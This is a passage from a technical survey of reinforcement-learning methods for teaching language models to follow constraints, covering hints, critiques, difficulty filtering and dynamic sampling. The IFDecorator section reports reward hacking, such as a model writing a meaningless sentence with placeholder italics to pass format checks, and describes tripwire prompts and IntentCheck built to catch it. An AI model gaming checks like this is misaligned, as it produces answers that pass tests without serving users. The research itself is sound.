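The method generates a separate checking program for each constraint and rewrites any program that fails more than one of six test cases. On 108 answers to IFEval prompts, these programs accepted none of the 27 bad answers but rejected 15 of the 81 good ones. A judge model accepted four bad answers and rejected 29 good ones. Rejecting good answers is the safer mistake when building training pairs, because it wastes data but doesn't teach the model anything false. But the method uses only constraints that programs can check, whereas HiR also relabels soft constraints.

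Cross-relational learning and HiR reach similar scores on unfamiliar hard constraints. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.9 when trained with cross-relational pairs on IFBench's training prompts, and 35.8 when trained with HiR on its broader training set. Cross-relational learning needed 12,000 training examples and a stronger model to write the answers. HiR needed about 17,000 prompts, five passes through them and repeated sampling, but the model being trained wrote all the answers.

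## Helping the model produce a success: hints and revised answers

HiR deletes missed constraints from the request. Another group of methods keeps the request unchanged and gives the model extra information while it writes, such as a grading checklist or a critique of a failed attempt. The model succeeds more often with this help, but users won't supply it, so training then teaches the model to write the same kind of answer from the request alone.

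For the houseplant request, the extra information might be an outline with one bullet on light, one on watering and one on hardiness. A policy that usually writes four bullets would probably write three if its prompt included that outline. The training pair would then be the original request, without the outline, and the three-bullet answer.

### Why exact weighting cancels the help

Policy-gradient training needs an average over answers to the original request $x$, but the helped answers come from a prompt that also contains a hint $h$. Importance sampling can correct for this by giving each answer the weight

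$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,h)}$$

An answer that the hint made more likely gets a weight below 1. As Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, the expected update is then the same as with unaided sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,h)}\big[w(y)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

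Suppose a hint raises the success rate from 2% to 40%. The weights must bring successes back to 2% of the total, so the average weight is 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05 for successes produced with the hint and 0.98 / 0.60 = 1.63 for failures produced with it.

| Sampling | Successes per 100 answers | Average weight of a success | Total weight of successes | Groups of 8 with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
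| Unaided | 2 | 1 | 2 | 85% |
| Hinted, exact weights | 40 | 0.05 | 2 | 2% |
| Hinted, no weights | 40 | 1 | 40 | 2% |

With exact weights, the hint can still help by lowering the variance. If every helped success had a weight of exactly 0.05, the estimate of how much successes contribute would be as precise as one from 33 times as many unaided samples. But in practice the weights are multiplied over hundreds of tokens and vary enormously. Among 40 helped successes, one might have a weight of 1.6 and the rest about 0.01 each, so the update would depend mostly on a single answer, much as it does without hints. If the unaided policy never succeeds, every helped success has a weight of zero.

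Leaving out the weights introduces bias, but each helped success then counts in full. The update resembles supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations, and the policy can learn answers it would hardly ever have written by itself. However, the update may not improve the unaided success rate, because it also reinforces any feature of the helped answers that makes sense only with the hint.

### RuscaRL: grading criteria as hints

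RuscaRL, which first appeared in August 2025, puts grading criteria in the prompt and gradually takes them away. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, applied it to medical advice, writing, science and constraint-following. Every training question has a rubric of weighted criteria, and the method handles each question as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers from prompts that contain different shares of the rubric, falling evenly from all of it to none. If the rubric has 12 criteria, the prompts contain 12, 10, 9, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0.
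2. A judge model checks each answer against the whole rubric, and the answer earns a weighted form of partial credit.
3. GRPO compares the eight rewards.
4. The update changes the probability of each answer given the original question, without any criteria.

The share of criteria also falls during training, along an S-shaped curve centred about a fifth of the way through the run for most models. It drops from 90% to 10% of its starting level over just 4% of the run.

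RuscaRL's update is biased because it doesn't correct for the criteria in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that corrects for them using each token's ratio separately. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, the corrected version scored 44.8, the uncorrected version 56.4, and training without hints 52.0. The ratio is lowest for tokens that the hint made much more likely, so the correction probably removed most of what the hint had contributed.

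The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained separately for each field.

| Training | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 45.2 | 71.0 | 26.8 |
| Rubric reward, no hints | 52.0 | 53.7 | 75.1 | 29.3 |
| Whole rubric in every training prompt | 36.8 | 45.9 | 71.9 | 28.6 |
| RuscaRL | 56.4 | 56.1 | 75.3 | 31.0 |

Two other baselines, which encourage exploration without hints, scored 53.6 and 51.3 on HealthBench. RuscaRL's lead over the plain rubric reward was larger with two Qwen3 models, at 6.9 and 7.8 points, so the medical result looks fairly solid. The lead shrank to 1.4 points when Qwen2.5 was first trained to imitate answers from GPT-4.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that demonstrations and hints both help a model find good answers, so their benefits overlap.

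### Hidden criteria and stated constraints

The gains on IFEval and IFBench were only 0.2 and 1.7 points, probably because prompts with constraint lists already state the criteria. Medical questions usually don't. In one HealthBench conversation, a user who vomits after every attempt to eat asks how to make it stop. The rubric awards points for listing several possible causes, asking about fever, medicines and pregnancy, and recommending emergency care. The user requested none of this, so putting the criteria in the prompt gives the policy new information.

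For constraint-following, Zhou and colleagues used the IF-RLVR prompts with up to five constraints, and GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics for them. Many of the resulting hints must have repeated the prompt, which already stated the constraints. Repetition may remind a policy of a constraint it tends to overlook, but it won't help a policy that can't count to 60 words.

The source of the reward seems to matter more than the hints here. Pyatkin and colleagues used programs as checkers and raised the same starting model to 45.9 on IFBench, almost 15 points above RuscaRL, although the two training runs also differed in other ways.

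Rubrics resemble soft constraints in that a judge can mark each criterion as met or unmet. But many rubric criteria require extra content, so an answer can often meet one more by adding a sentence. That sentence may break a constraint that applies to the whole answer, such as a word limit. The rubric reward also adds up points and never requires meeting every criterion. Large gains on open-ended questions are therefore weak evidence that the same hints would help a policy satisfy every constraint on a list.

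### RISE-RL: hints about what the policy keeps missing

Putting helped and unaided answers in the same group can also make the update discourage the best unaided answer. Suppose four unaided answers earn 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the group contains only these four, the best gets an advantage of +1.41. If the group also contains four helped answers that each earn 0.9, the best unaided answer falls below the mean and its advantage drops to −0.19.

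Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, kept the two kinds of answer apart. Their method, from August 2026, has these steps:

1. The policy writes eight unaided answers, and ordinary GRPO learns from them.
2. The method multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of answers that failed it, then picks the five highest-scoring criteria, or fewer if fewer were missed.
3. It adds those criteria to the prompt, and the policy writes eight more answers.
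4. The judge scores the new answers on the full rubric, and the method keeps those that beat the average unaided answer.
5. A separate loss raises the probability of the kept answers given the original prompt.

The separate loss accepts bias deliberately. It gives a larger push to answers with a larger improvement and to tokens that the unaided policy finds unlikely. If the unaided policy gives a token probability $p$, the weight on its ordinary fine-tuning update is

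$$\frac{0.1}{p+0.1}$$

A token with 1% probability gets a weight of 0.91, and one with 90% probability gets 0.10. Importance weighting would usually do the reverse, shrinking the update for answers that are likely only with the hint.

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on writing, chat, health and science prompts from RubricHub. RubricHub also has an instruction-following section, but they didn't use it, so RISE-RL has no direct result on constraint lists. The averages below cover eight benchmarks.

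| Training | 4B, average | 14B, average | 14B, creative writing | 14B, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 57.1 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Rubric reward, no hints | 56.2 | 67.2 | 64.9 | 57.9 |
| RuscaRL | 48.2 | 58.9 | 42.8 | 50.9 |
| RISE-RL | 57.5 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 59.4 |

RISE-RL generates twice as many answers while it is using hints, so some of its lead could come from extra computation. To check this, the researchers trained the smaller model without hints for about the same time as RISE-RL. It scored 58.2 on writing, compared with 59.4 with RISE-RL, a lead about half as large as in the original comparison.

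In ablations on science questions, the full method averaged 63.1. Using every helped answer instead of only the better ones lowered the average to 60.4, and choosing the five criteria at random lowered it to 59.5. Most of each drop came from GPQA-Diamond, a test of only 198 questions on which repeated evaluations of one model varied by 2.5 points. On writing, hints that included five missed criteria worked better than hints that included one, ten or all of them.

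RuscaRL did much worse here than training without hints, which is puzzling because the original finding was the reverse. Its training reward collapsed when the hints ended, about 100 steps into a 500-step run. Some drop was unavoidable because the earlier rewards came partly from answers written with hints. But the training also harmed the 14-billion-parameter model, which finished 22 points below its starting score on creative writing.

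The comparison isn't fully controlled. Hou and colleagues ran RuscaRL with its own sampling temperature and drift penalty, while the other two reinforcement learning methods shared a different set-up. Zhou and colleagues had adjusted the temperature or the timing of the hints for some models, and RuscaRL may need that tuning.

### Deciding when to withdraw help

RISE-RL's results suggest that stopping the hints at some point matters more than exactly when they stop. With the larger model on health questions, stopping after 20, 40, 60 or 100 steps gave averages between 72.0 and 73.1. Keeping the hints throughout gave 71.1, barely above the 70.9 from training without them. Hou and colleagues normally chose the step from a preliminary run, but the simple rule of stopping once the training reward had risen by 0.1 worked about as well on writing and slightly better on science.

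Those schedules withdraw help from every prompt at once. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed deciding this separately for each question. Its method, Rubric-Structured Reinforcement Learning (RSRL), sorts criteria from different science questions into six shared skills, such as explaining mechanisms and assessing evidence.

Before each update, the policy writes four unaided answers, and the method estimates which skill is weakest. It helps only if that skill is well below a target and the four answers either all score zero or include few good scores. When it helps, it guides four of the next eight answers and leaves the rest unaided. Otherwise all eight are unaided. If the skill improves enough, the help stops at the next check.

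RSRL keeps the importance weights and tries to reduce their variance. Because half the answers are unaided, it can use the mixture of both distributions as the denominator:

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\tfrac12\,\pi(y\mid x)+\tfrac12\,\pi_{\text{guided}}(y\mid x)}$$

This weight can't exceed 2. In the example with success rates of 2% and 40%, 21% of the mixed samples would succeed, and those successes would have an average weight of 0.095. The method still has some bias, because each answer's advantage depends on the other answers in the group.

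RSRL trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,460 science questions. The model scored 71.9 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with grading criteria, compared with 69.4 for a rubric reward without hints and 69.3 for RuscaRL. RSRL also led by 2.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, but by only 0.1 on held-out RubricHub questions. On the three benchmarks other than ResearchQA, RuscaRL trailed the rubric reward without hints by 2 to 3 points, a much smaller deficit than in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

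The guidance probably did not cause RSRL's gains. The method adjusts each token's probability by at most about 16%, so a five-token closing phrase could become at most about twice as likely. That is little help to a policy that almost never writes the phrase. In a check on 900 questions, guidance raised the score on the targeted skill by an average of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Yet removing guidance lowered the overall score on a 128-question test from 55.4 to 48.4, below the 54.3 from the plain rubric reward. Removing such weak guidance is unlikely to explain a 7-point drop, so differences between runs may account for much of it. Huang and colleagues also didn't test the withdrawal rule separately from the rest of the method.

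### Revised answers in 2024: AutoIF and SPaR

A critique of a particular answer can add information even when the user has stated every constraint. For example, telling the model "You wrote four bullets, so remove one" is more useful than repeating that the answer needs three. Researchers were working on getting better training answers from the model itself before the rubric methods appeared. Two projects from 2024 show how this approach developed.

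*Self-play with Execution Feedback* (June 2024) introduced AutoIF, which filters answers but doesn't revise them. A model writes new instructions, programs that check whether answers follow them, and test cases that check the programs. Answers that pass are used for supervised fine-tuning or in preference pairs. On FollowBench, this raised Qwen2 72B's score by 4.6 points and Llama 3 70B's by 5.6, generally more than smaller models gained. AutoIF makes answers easy to check but doesn't make a sampled answer more likely to pass, so a weak model needs either many more attempts or a stronger model to write the answers.

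*SPaR* (December 2024) tries to obtain a successful answer by repairing a failed one. It prompts a model to check the failed answer constraint by constraint, list the constraints it breaks and write a refined version. The refinements form the branches of a tree, which the method searches for a version that passes. The failed answer and its corrected version then become a preference pair.

The corrected answer stays close to the failed one, which makes the pair more informative. DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two answers, so if both start with the same words, those tokens cancel out. Suppose the corrected houseplant answer is a copy of the failed one without its last bullet. The two answers then differ only in whether they stop after the third bullet, which is what the policy needs to learn.

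Two answers sampled independently might also differ in the plant they recommend, the order of the advice and the wording of every sentence. *SPaR* points out that this variation can hide the difference that determines whether an answer follows the constraint.

This is worse when successes are rare, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each independent pair differs in one relevant choice and 20 irrelevant ones, and each irrelevant choice is equally likely to favour either side. After $N$ pairs, the relevant pushes add up to $N$, while the irrelevant ones partly cancel and have a combined size of about $\sqrt{20N}$. With 100 pairs, the relevant part is 100 and the irrelevant part about 45. With only four pairs, they are 4 and about 9, so most of the update is noise. Close pairs avoid most of that noise, even in small numbers, because they differ in fewer irrelevant choices.

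Training on refined answers without importance weights introduces bias, as RuscaRL and RISE-RL do. The bias should do limited harm when the edits are light, because the policy wrote most of the text without help.

### Training the first attempt to match the revised one

In February 2026, Song and colleagues used critiques in reinforcement learning. The policy answers a question, a larger model writes a critique, and the policy tries again with the question, its first answer and the critique in the prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts mainly teaches the policy to use critiques, which a user usually won't provide. Song and colleagues therefore added a term that trains the policy to produce the revised answer on its first attempt.

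Their method drops the importance weights, even though this introduces bias. Versions that kept the weights but capped them were less stable and scored lower.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose one of eight first attempts succeeds and, after good critiques, all eight revisions do. The revisions' rewards then have zero variance, so using their own mean as the baseline would make every advantage zero. The method instead subtracts the mean of the first attempts, 0.125, which gives each revision an advantage of 0.875. The signal disappears only if all the first attempts succeed too.

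A separate variant trains the policy to predict the critique of its own answer. The policy can learn from a failure even if no revision succeeds, because the critique is the training text.

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-235B as the critic. The table shows the percentage of problems that the policy solved on its first attempt, without a critique.

| Task | Before | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, both attempts | Training on revised answers | Predicting the critique |
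|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about who is lying | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

The gains were largest on puzzles that the model almost never solved at first, so critiques can help when successes are very rare. On mathematics, where the model already solved more than a third of the problems, the gains over one-attempt GRPO were only 2 to 4 points. In story writing, training on revised answers raised the score from 6.8 under one-attempt GRPO to 8.8 out of 10. None of the tasks involved following a list of explicit constraints. The critic also had almost 30 times as many parameters as the policy, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge transferred from the larger model.

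### Dependence, leaked criteria and weak critics

A policy can learn to use hints without learning to succeed when they are absent. In the RuscaRL experiments, leaving the whole rubric in every training prompt gave a score of 36.8 on HealthBench, 15 points below training with no hints. Fading the hints but computing the update with the criteria still in the prompt also did badly, scoring 45.7. Both runs trained the model to answer well when given the criteria, but the test prompts didn't include them. All the biased methods described here therefore remove the hints from the prompt before computing the update.

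Removing the help creates its own risk, because the answer may still refer to it. A helped answer might begin "In line with the guidelines above", and training would teach the policy to write that to users who gave no guidelines. A revised answer might begin by apologising for a fourth bullet that the user never saw. Such answers can still earn full marks unless a criterion forbids these remarks.

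RuscaRL's prompt forbids any mention of the criteria and describes revealing them as cheating. The hint templates in RISE-RL contain no such ban. SPaR's prompt asks for the reflection first and the final answer between separate markers, so the trainer can discard the reflection. This is probably safer because it doesn't depend on the model obeying a ban.

Critique-based methods also need a critic that can find the fault. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, training on the revised answers was much less effective. If the critic overlooks the extra bullet, the policy gets no feedback that would lead it to remove the bullet, and if the same model also judges the revision, the failed answer becomes a positive example. SPaR's prompt calls for a single verdict on all the constraints together. QwQ-32B missed most failures when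 it judged soft constraints this way, although SPaR's prompt also includes step-by-step checks.

Hard constraints are a promising case for critiques because a program can report the exact fault, such as "64 words, limit 60", with very little computation. But the policy must still be able to act on the report. If it can't cut four words from an answer when told to, neither a hint nor a critique will produce the success it needs to learn from.

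## Choosing prompts the model can sometimes satisfy: IFDecorator and constraint decomposition

Hints raise the success rate by changing the policy's input during generation. Another approach is to change the training prompts so that more groups of answers contain both successes and failures. IFDecorator builds instructions to a target difficulty, constraint decomposition adds shorter versions of each instruction, and dynamic sampling discards groups in which every answer received the same reward.

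### Why middling prompts teach most per sample

A policy that meets each constraint 60% of the time produces a mixed group of eight on 98% of attempts at a single-constraint prompt, but on only 32% of attempts at a prompt with six constraints. Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they move the policy. If $k$ of $G$ answers succeed under the strict reward, the sizes of the GRPO advantages add up to

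$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}|A_i|=2\sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

In a group of eight, the total is 5.3 with one success and 8 with four. The table combines the two effects. A success rate above 50% gives the same values as one equally far below it.

| Success rate | Mixed groups of eight | Average size of the advantages, relative to a 50% prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 25% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 57% | 45% |
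| 4.7% (six constraints) | 32% | 24% |
| 0.6% (ten constraints) | 5% | 3% |

*Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) similarly proves that the expected size of the gradient is greatest at a success rate of 50%. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its argument on the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$, which also peaks at 50%.

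The peak is broad, so a trainer doesn't need to hit 50% exactly. Dropping from 50% to 25% loses less than a fifth of the signal, and the steep losses come below about 10%. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) reports that on Countdown, a number puzzle, choosing prompts with a predicted success rate of 30% or 70% worked worse than choosing prompts at 50%. Aiming for the middle probably helped mainly by leaving room for prediction errors. The difficulty predictions were less accurate at the 30% and 70% targets, and the batches filled up with prompts that the model always failed or always solved. With perfect predictions, 94% of groups of eight would still contain both successes and failures at a 30% target.

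All of this concerns the size of the update, not its value. The policy may learn more from one success on a prompt it nearly always fails than from another success on a familiar one.

### Building instructions to a target difficulty

Many data sets measure difficulty by the number of constraints. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured it directly by having a model attempt each instruction. They found that many instructions with few constraints were hard and many with long lists of constraints were easy. Counting constraints also can't detect whether they contradict each other.

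Their method, from August 2025, started with about 21,000 instructions from public data sets. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct served as both the writer that made instructions harder and the solver that attempted them:

1. The solver writes eight answers, and the checkers calculate the share that meet every constraint.
2. If between one and four answers pass, the instruction is suitable and the method keeps it.
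3. If more than four pass, the writer adds constraints. Each hard constraint comes with a checking program, and each soft one with a checklist of yes-or-no questions for a judge model.
4. If none pass, the instruction may be too hard or impossible, so the writer starts again from the original.

The checks have to change along with the instruction. If the writer added a request for a warm tone but no check for it, the pass rate would stay the same and the measured difficulty would be wrong.

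After five rounds, 7,324 instructions were suitable. Another 10,772 still had no passing answer, and Guo and colleagues discarded them. They then removed mathematics, code and reasoning tasks, which their checkers couldn't grade. That left 3,625 instructions for training and 200 for validation. The whole process took about 25 hours on eight GPUs.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the solver satisfies an instruction 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, so the discarded group must have included some feasible instructions as well as impossible ones.

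A later method, *SEIF* (2026), also trains the instruction writer with GRPO, alongside the model that follows the instructions.

### IntentCheck and tripwires

IFDecorator gives a reward of 1 if an answer passes every program, every checklist and a further test called IntentCheck, and 0 otherwise. For IntentCheck, a judge model reads the request without its strict constraints and decides whether the answer does what the user wanted. The flower-shop answer made of five repeated keywords would fail because it never mentions a discount. Unlike the preference bonus in IF-RLVR, passing IntentCheck can't make up for a broken constraint. The drawback is that the extra condition lowers the success rate.

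Guo and colleagues measured reward hacking separately, with prompts they called trip wires. Each is designed to elicit a known shortcut. For example, a prompt may ask for a blog title in double angle brackets and show the format with the placeholder "title" in brackets. A program then checks whether the answer just copies the placeholder. Checks for other trip wires detect empty list items, repeated characters and copied section markers. The hacking rate is the share of these prompts on which the answer matches at least one listed pattern.

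The tripwires do not affect the reward, so training does not push the policy to evade them. But they can only detect shortcuts that the researchers thought of. For example, a policy that gave very short but otherwise normal answers would not trigger any of them.

Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate reached 65.7% when it trained with programs as the only checkers. Adding checklists for soft constraints reduced this only slightly, and a penalty for drift didn't solve the problem either. The paper reports that IntentCheck reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. The 14.5% is probably the rate before training, because the runs without IntentCheck had much higher rates. IntentCheck worked almost as well with a 7-billion-parameter judge as with the 32-billion-parameter one.

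A run without IntentCheck scored 90.0 on IFEval, higher than any model in the paper's main comparison, but a model trained this way can score well without doing what the prompt asks. In one example from such training, the prompt asked for the sentiment of a restaurant review, in capital letters and with at least two phrases in italics. The model wrote a meaningless sentence in which the italicised phrases were "ITALIC TEXT" and "TEXT".

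### Results and ablations for IFDecorator

Guo and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, using five samples per prompt. The general average covers 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Model | IFEval, before and after | FollowBench, before and after | General average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6, 83.7 | 52.0, 56.1 | 67.0, 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9, 80.2 | 53.5, 56.5 | 56.4, 57.6 |
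| Qwen3-8B | 83.2, 85.4 | 63.3, 64.3 | 83.4, 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.5, 87.4 | 62.6, 66.8 | 75.3, 75.3 |

The writer drew many of its hard constraints from IFEval's own list, so the smaller gains on FollowBench are better evidence of general improvement. Those gains varied by constraint type. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 60.7 to 73.3 on format constraints and from 72.0 to 81.3 on style, but fell from 57.6 to 48.8 on content. Average scores on general benchmarks were stable, but some individual scores changed considerably. Llama lost 9 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks and gained almost 10 on GPQA-Diamond, a small and noisy test.

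The ablations used Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | IFEval | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.7 | 67.2 |
| Keeping instructions that were too hard | 79.1 | 66.5 |
| Keeping mathematics, logic and code | 79.3 | 62.4 |
| One question per answer instead of a checklist | 79.5 | 64.0 |
| Adding a penalty for drift | 82.6 | 65.9 |

Keeping the hardest instructions lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points, but this may be due more to wasted samples than to harm from the instructions themselves. If the unfiltered set had the same proportions as the output of the five rounds, about 60% of its prompts would have been too hard. The run would then have needed about 2.5 times as many prompts to get the same number of mixed groups, and longer training might have recovered some of the lost points. The ablation also doesn't test the upper limit of four passes out of eight.

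The difficulty band suited the 32-billion-parameter solver much better than the smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B attempted each training instruction 64 times and produced a correct answer for only 40% of them. Supervised fine-tuning on those correct answers left its IFEval score at 72.1, slightly below where it started, and DPO on its own answers did no better. Only 20% of the instructions had usable pairs for DPO. If every instruction with both correct and incorrect answers had given a usable pair, the small model must have solved another 20% of the instructions on all 64 attempts. That is hard to believe, because the larger model had failed each of them at least half the time, so the DPO count probably left out some pairs for other reasons.

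### Splitting an instruction into shorter ones

Constraint decomposition creates easier prompts by removing constraints before the policy answers. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, introduced the method in August 2025 and extended it to more models in October in *Instructions are all you need*. They began with 3,000 requests, and GPT-4o added up to five constraints to each. They then made a version with only the first constraint, one with the first two, and so on:

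| Level | Constraints on the houseplant request |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 60 words |
| 2 | Fewer than 60 words, three bullets |
| 3 | Fewer than 60 words, three bullets, warm tone |
| 4 | Fewer than 60 words, three bullets, warm tone, suitable for a beginner |

Training follows these levels in order, from one constraint to five. If the policy satisfies each constraint 60% of the time, its chance of satisfying all of them falls from 60% at level 1 to 7.8% at level 5. If practice on the early levels raises the rate per constraint to 80%, its chance at level 5 rises to 33% before it has trained on any five-constraint prompt.

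This differs from HiR, which deletes constraints after checking which ones an answer missed. Here the policy writes a new answer to each shorter prompt, so the shorter prompts can produce both failures and successes.

The data set contained 13,570 prompts with constraints, plus about 6,400 mathematics and science questions to preserve other abilities. Under loose scoring, training raised the IFEval score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 43.6 to 65.2 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 73.8 to 83.0. Larger models gained less on average. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, improved from 82.4 to 85.0. The table shows the ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model.

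| Training | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 | 55.2 |
| Full lists of constraints only | 67.7 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 57.7 |
| All levels, in order | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 60.7 |

Decomposition accounts for 4 of the 10 points gained on IFEval and about half the gain on FollowBench. But the run without it had no short prompts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training order from that of including easier prompts. Training on the same levels in random order would separate them.

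Decomposition is unlikely to have helped mainly by avoiding zero-variance groups. The method gives partial credit, and its soft-constraint checker returns a probability instead of a yes or no, so the rewards in a group should rarely all be equal, even with five constraints. Short prompts may have helped by making it clearer which constraint earned the reward, since with only one constraint there is no doubt.

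### Training a checker on left-out constraints

Decomposition also yields training data for the soft-constraint checker. An answer to the level 3 prompt was supposed to have a warm tone, so it becomes an example of meeting that constraint. An answer to the level 2 prompt was written without any request for warmth, so it becomes an example of failing. If $o_k$ is an answer to the prompt with the first $k$ constraints, and $f(o,c)$ is the checker's estimate of the probability that answer $o$ meets constraint $c$, training minimises

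$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\log f(o_k,c_k)+\log\big(1-f(o_{k-1},c_k)\big)\Big]$$

Neither people nor a stronger judge model need to label the answers, although GPT-4o still writes the constraints.

Some of the labels will be wrong, because a model may write warmly without being asked or fail to do so when asked. Suppose it writes warmly 60% of the time when asked and 20% when not. Then 75% of the warm answers are labelled "met", compared with 33% of the others. If the wrong labels follow no other pattern, a well-trained checker will score warm answers at 0.75 and the rest at 0.33. It still ranks them correctly, but the gap is only 0.42. A program checking a hard constraint gives a gap of 1, so averaging the two kinds of score would give hard constraints more weight. If the model always writes warmly, asked or not, the labels contain no information about warmth.

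The real labels seem better than those in this example. Human annotators ranked 50 sets of five answers by how well they met the constraints, and their rankings almost matched the order of the levels. A checker trained on the automatic labels was 85.3% accurate, compared with 86.1% for one trained on human labels.

The finished 7-billion-parameter checker took 0.3 seconds to score a set of answers to a five-constraint prompt, while QwQ-32B took 37 seconds when it judged each constraint separately. QwQ-32B agreed more closely with human rankings, but the policies trained with the two checkers scored similarly on IFEval (71.7 with the small checker, 72.5 with QwQ-32B) and FollowBench (49.1 and 51.1). On CFBench, the policy trained with QwQ-32B scored 4 points higher.

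### Drawing groups until the batch is full

Dynamic sampling needs no new prompts. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025) introduced it for mathematics. The policy answers each prompt in a batch several times, and the trainer discards every prompt whose answers all succeeded or all failed. It then draws more prompts from the existing set until it has a full batch with both successes and failures for each prompt. *Olmo 3* uses the same rule for constraint-following.

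Suppose a batch needs 64 mixed groups of eight answers, and the trainer discards 68% of groups, as in the six-constraint example. It must then draw about 200 prompts and generate about 1,600 answers instead of 512. If generation takes 83% of the time in an ordinary step, as it did in the *Rubrics to Tokens* run without the extra model, each step takes about 2.8 times as long.

Each step also trains on 64 mixed groups, compared with about 20 in ordinary GRPO. The time per mixed group falls by about 11% because the trainer no longer computes updates for groups that provide no learning signal. Dynamic sampling mainly makes updates steadier, since the number of useful groups no longer shrinks as more prompts become too easy. It doesn't reduce the sampling needed to find a success.

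On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any change in DAPO. Yu and colleagues added it last, so its effect without the other changes is unknown. They also report that total training time barely changed. The model needed fewer steps, and generation time depended mostly on a few very long answers, so extra samples added little time. The second reason applies less to constraint-following, where answers are usually much shorter.

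Other results are less favourable to dynamic sampling. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked at around step 75, and training with dynamic sampling then did worse than training without it. The paper suggests that the method removes a prompt's correct answers and leaves only bad ones to compare. But DAPO's rule keeps or discards whole groups of answers, so this explanation could hold only if the experiment used a different rule. *Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that DAPO trained faster than GRPO on geometry problems with images but usually finished with lower scores. That paper tested the whole DAPO recipe against its own method, so dynamic sampling may not have caused the lower scores.

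### What happens to the prompts that filtering drops

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards most of the hardest prompts, which the policy most needs to learn, and biases training towards prompts of middling difficulty. Dynamic sampling does leave this bias uncorrected, but ordinary GRPO has it too, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to training anyway. Permanent filtering is riskier, because a prompt that dynamic sampling discards can return on the next pass through the data, but the 10,772 instructions that IFDecorator removed cannot.

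The usual reply is that hard prompts become reachable as the policy improves. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in simulated homes and laboratories using dynamic sampling, which it describes as keeping training close to the limit of what the policy can do. The table shows how that limit moves for prompts with constraints, measured by the share of groups of eight responses that contain both successes and failures under the strict reward.

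| Constraints | Policy meets each 60% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 83% | 57% |
| 6 | 32% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 97% |

The table also fits the earlier finding that training on up to five or six constraints worked better than training on up to three. A policy that meets each constraint 90% of the time satisfies a six-constraint prompt about half the time (53%).

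IFDecorator offers some indirect evidence that a model can start to satisfy prompts it failed at first. Qwen2.5-7B initially failed about 60% of its training instructions on all 64 attempts, yet it gained 11 points on IFEval. It trained for 600 steps, or about 11 passes through the data if each batch held 64 prompts, so it had many chances to start satisfying each instruction. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the failed instructions it later satisfied.

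Trainers can also give hard prompts more attention right away. *Reinforce-Ada* draws more samples for them. At a success rate of 4.7%, 49 samples give a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 32% for eight. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but makes the update stronger when the policy correctly answers a prompt it usually fails.

The table is based on the assumption that practice on short prompts improves every constraint in the long ones. If the policy never satisfies a particular constraint, decomposition can put that constraint in its own prompt, but GRPO still has no successful responses to reinforce.

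## Starting from a more capable model: Rufus-Air and trained reasoning

Decomposition, hints and relabelling all help a policy that rarely succeeds. A developer can also start constraint training with a policy that succeeds more often, either because earlier training made it more capable or because it reasons before answering. *Rufus-Air*, a September 2026 training recipe from Amazon researchers, uses this approach.

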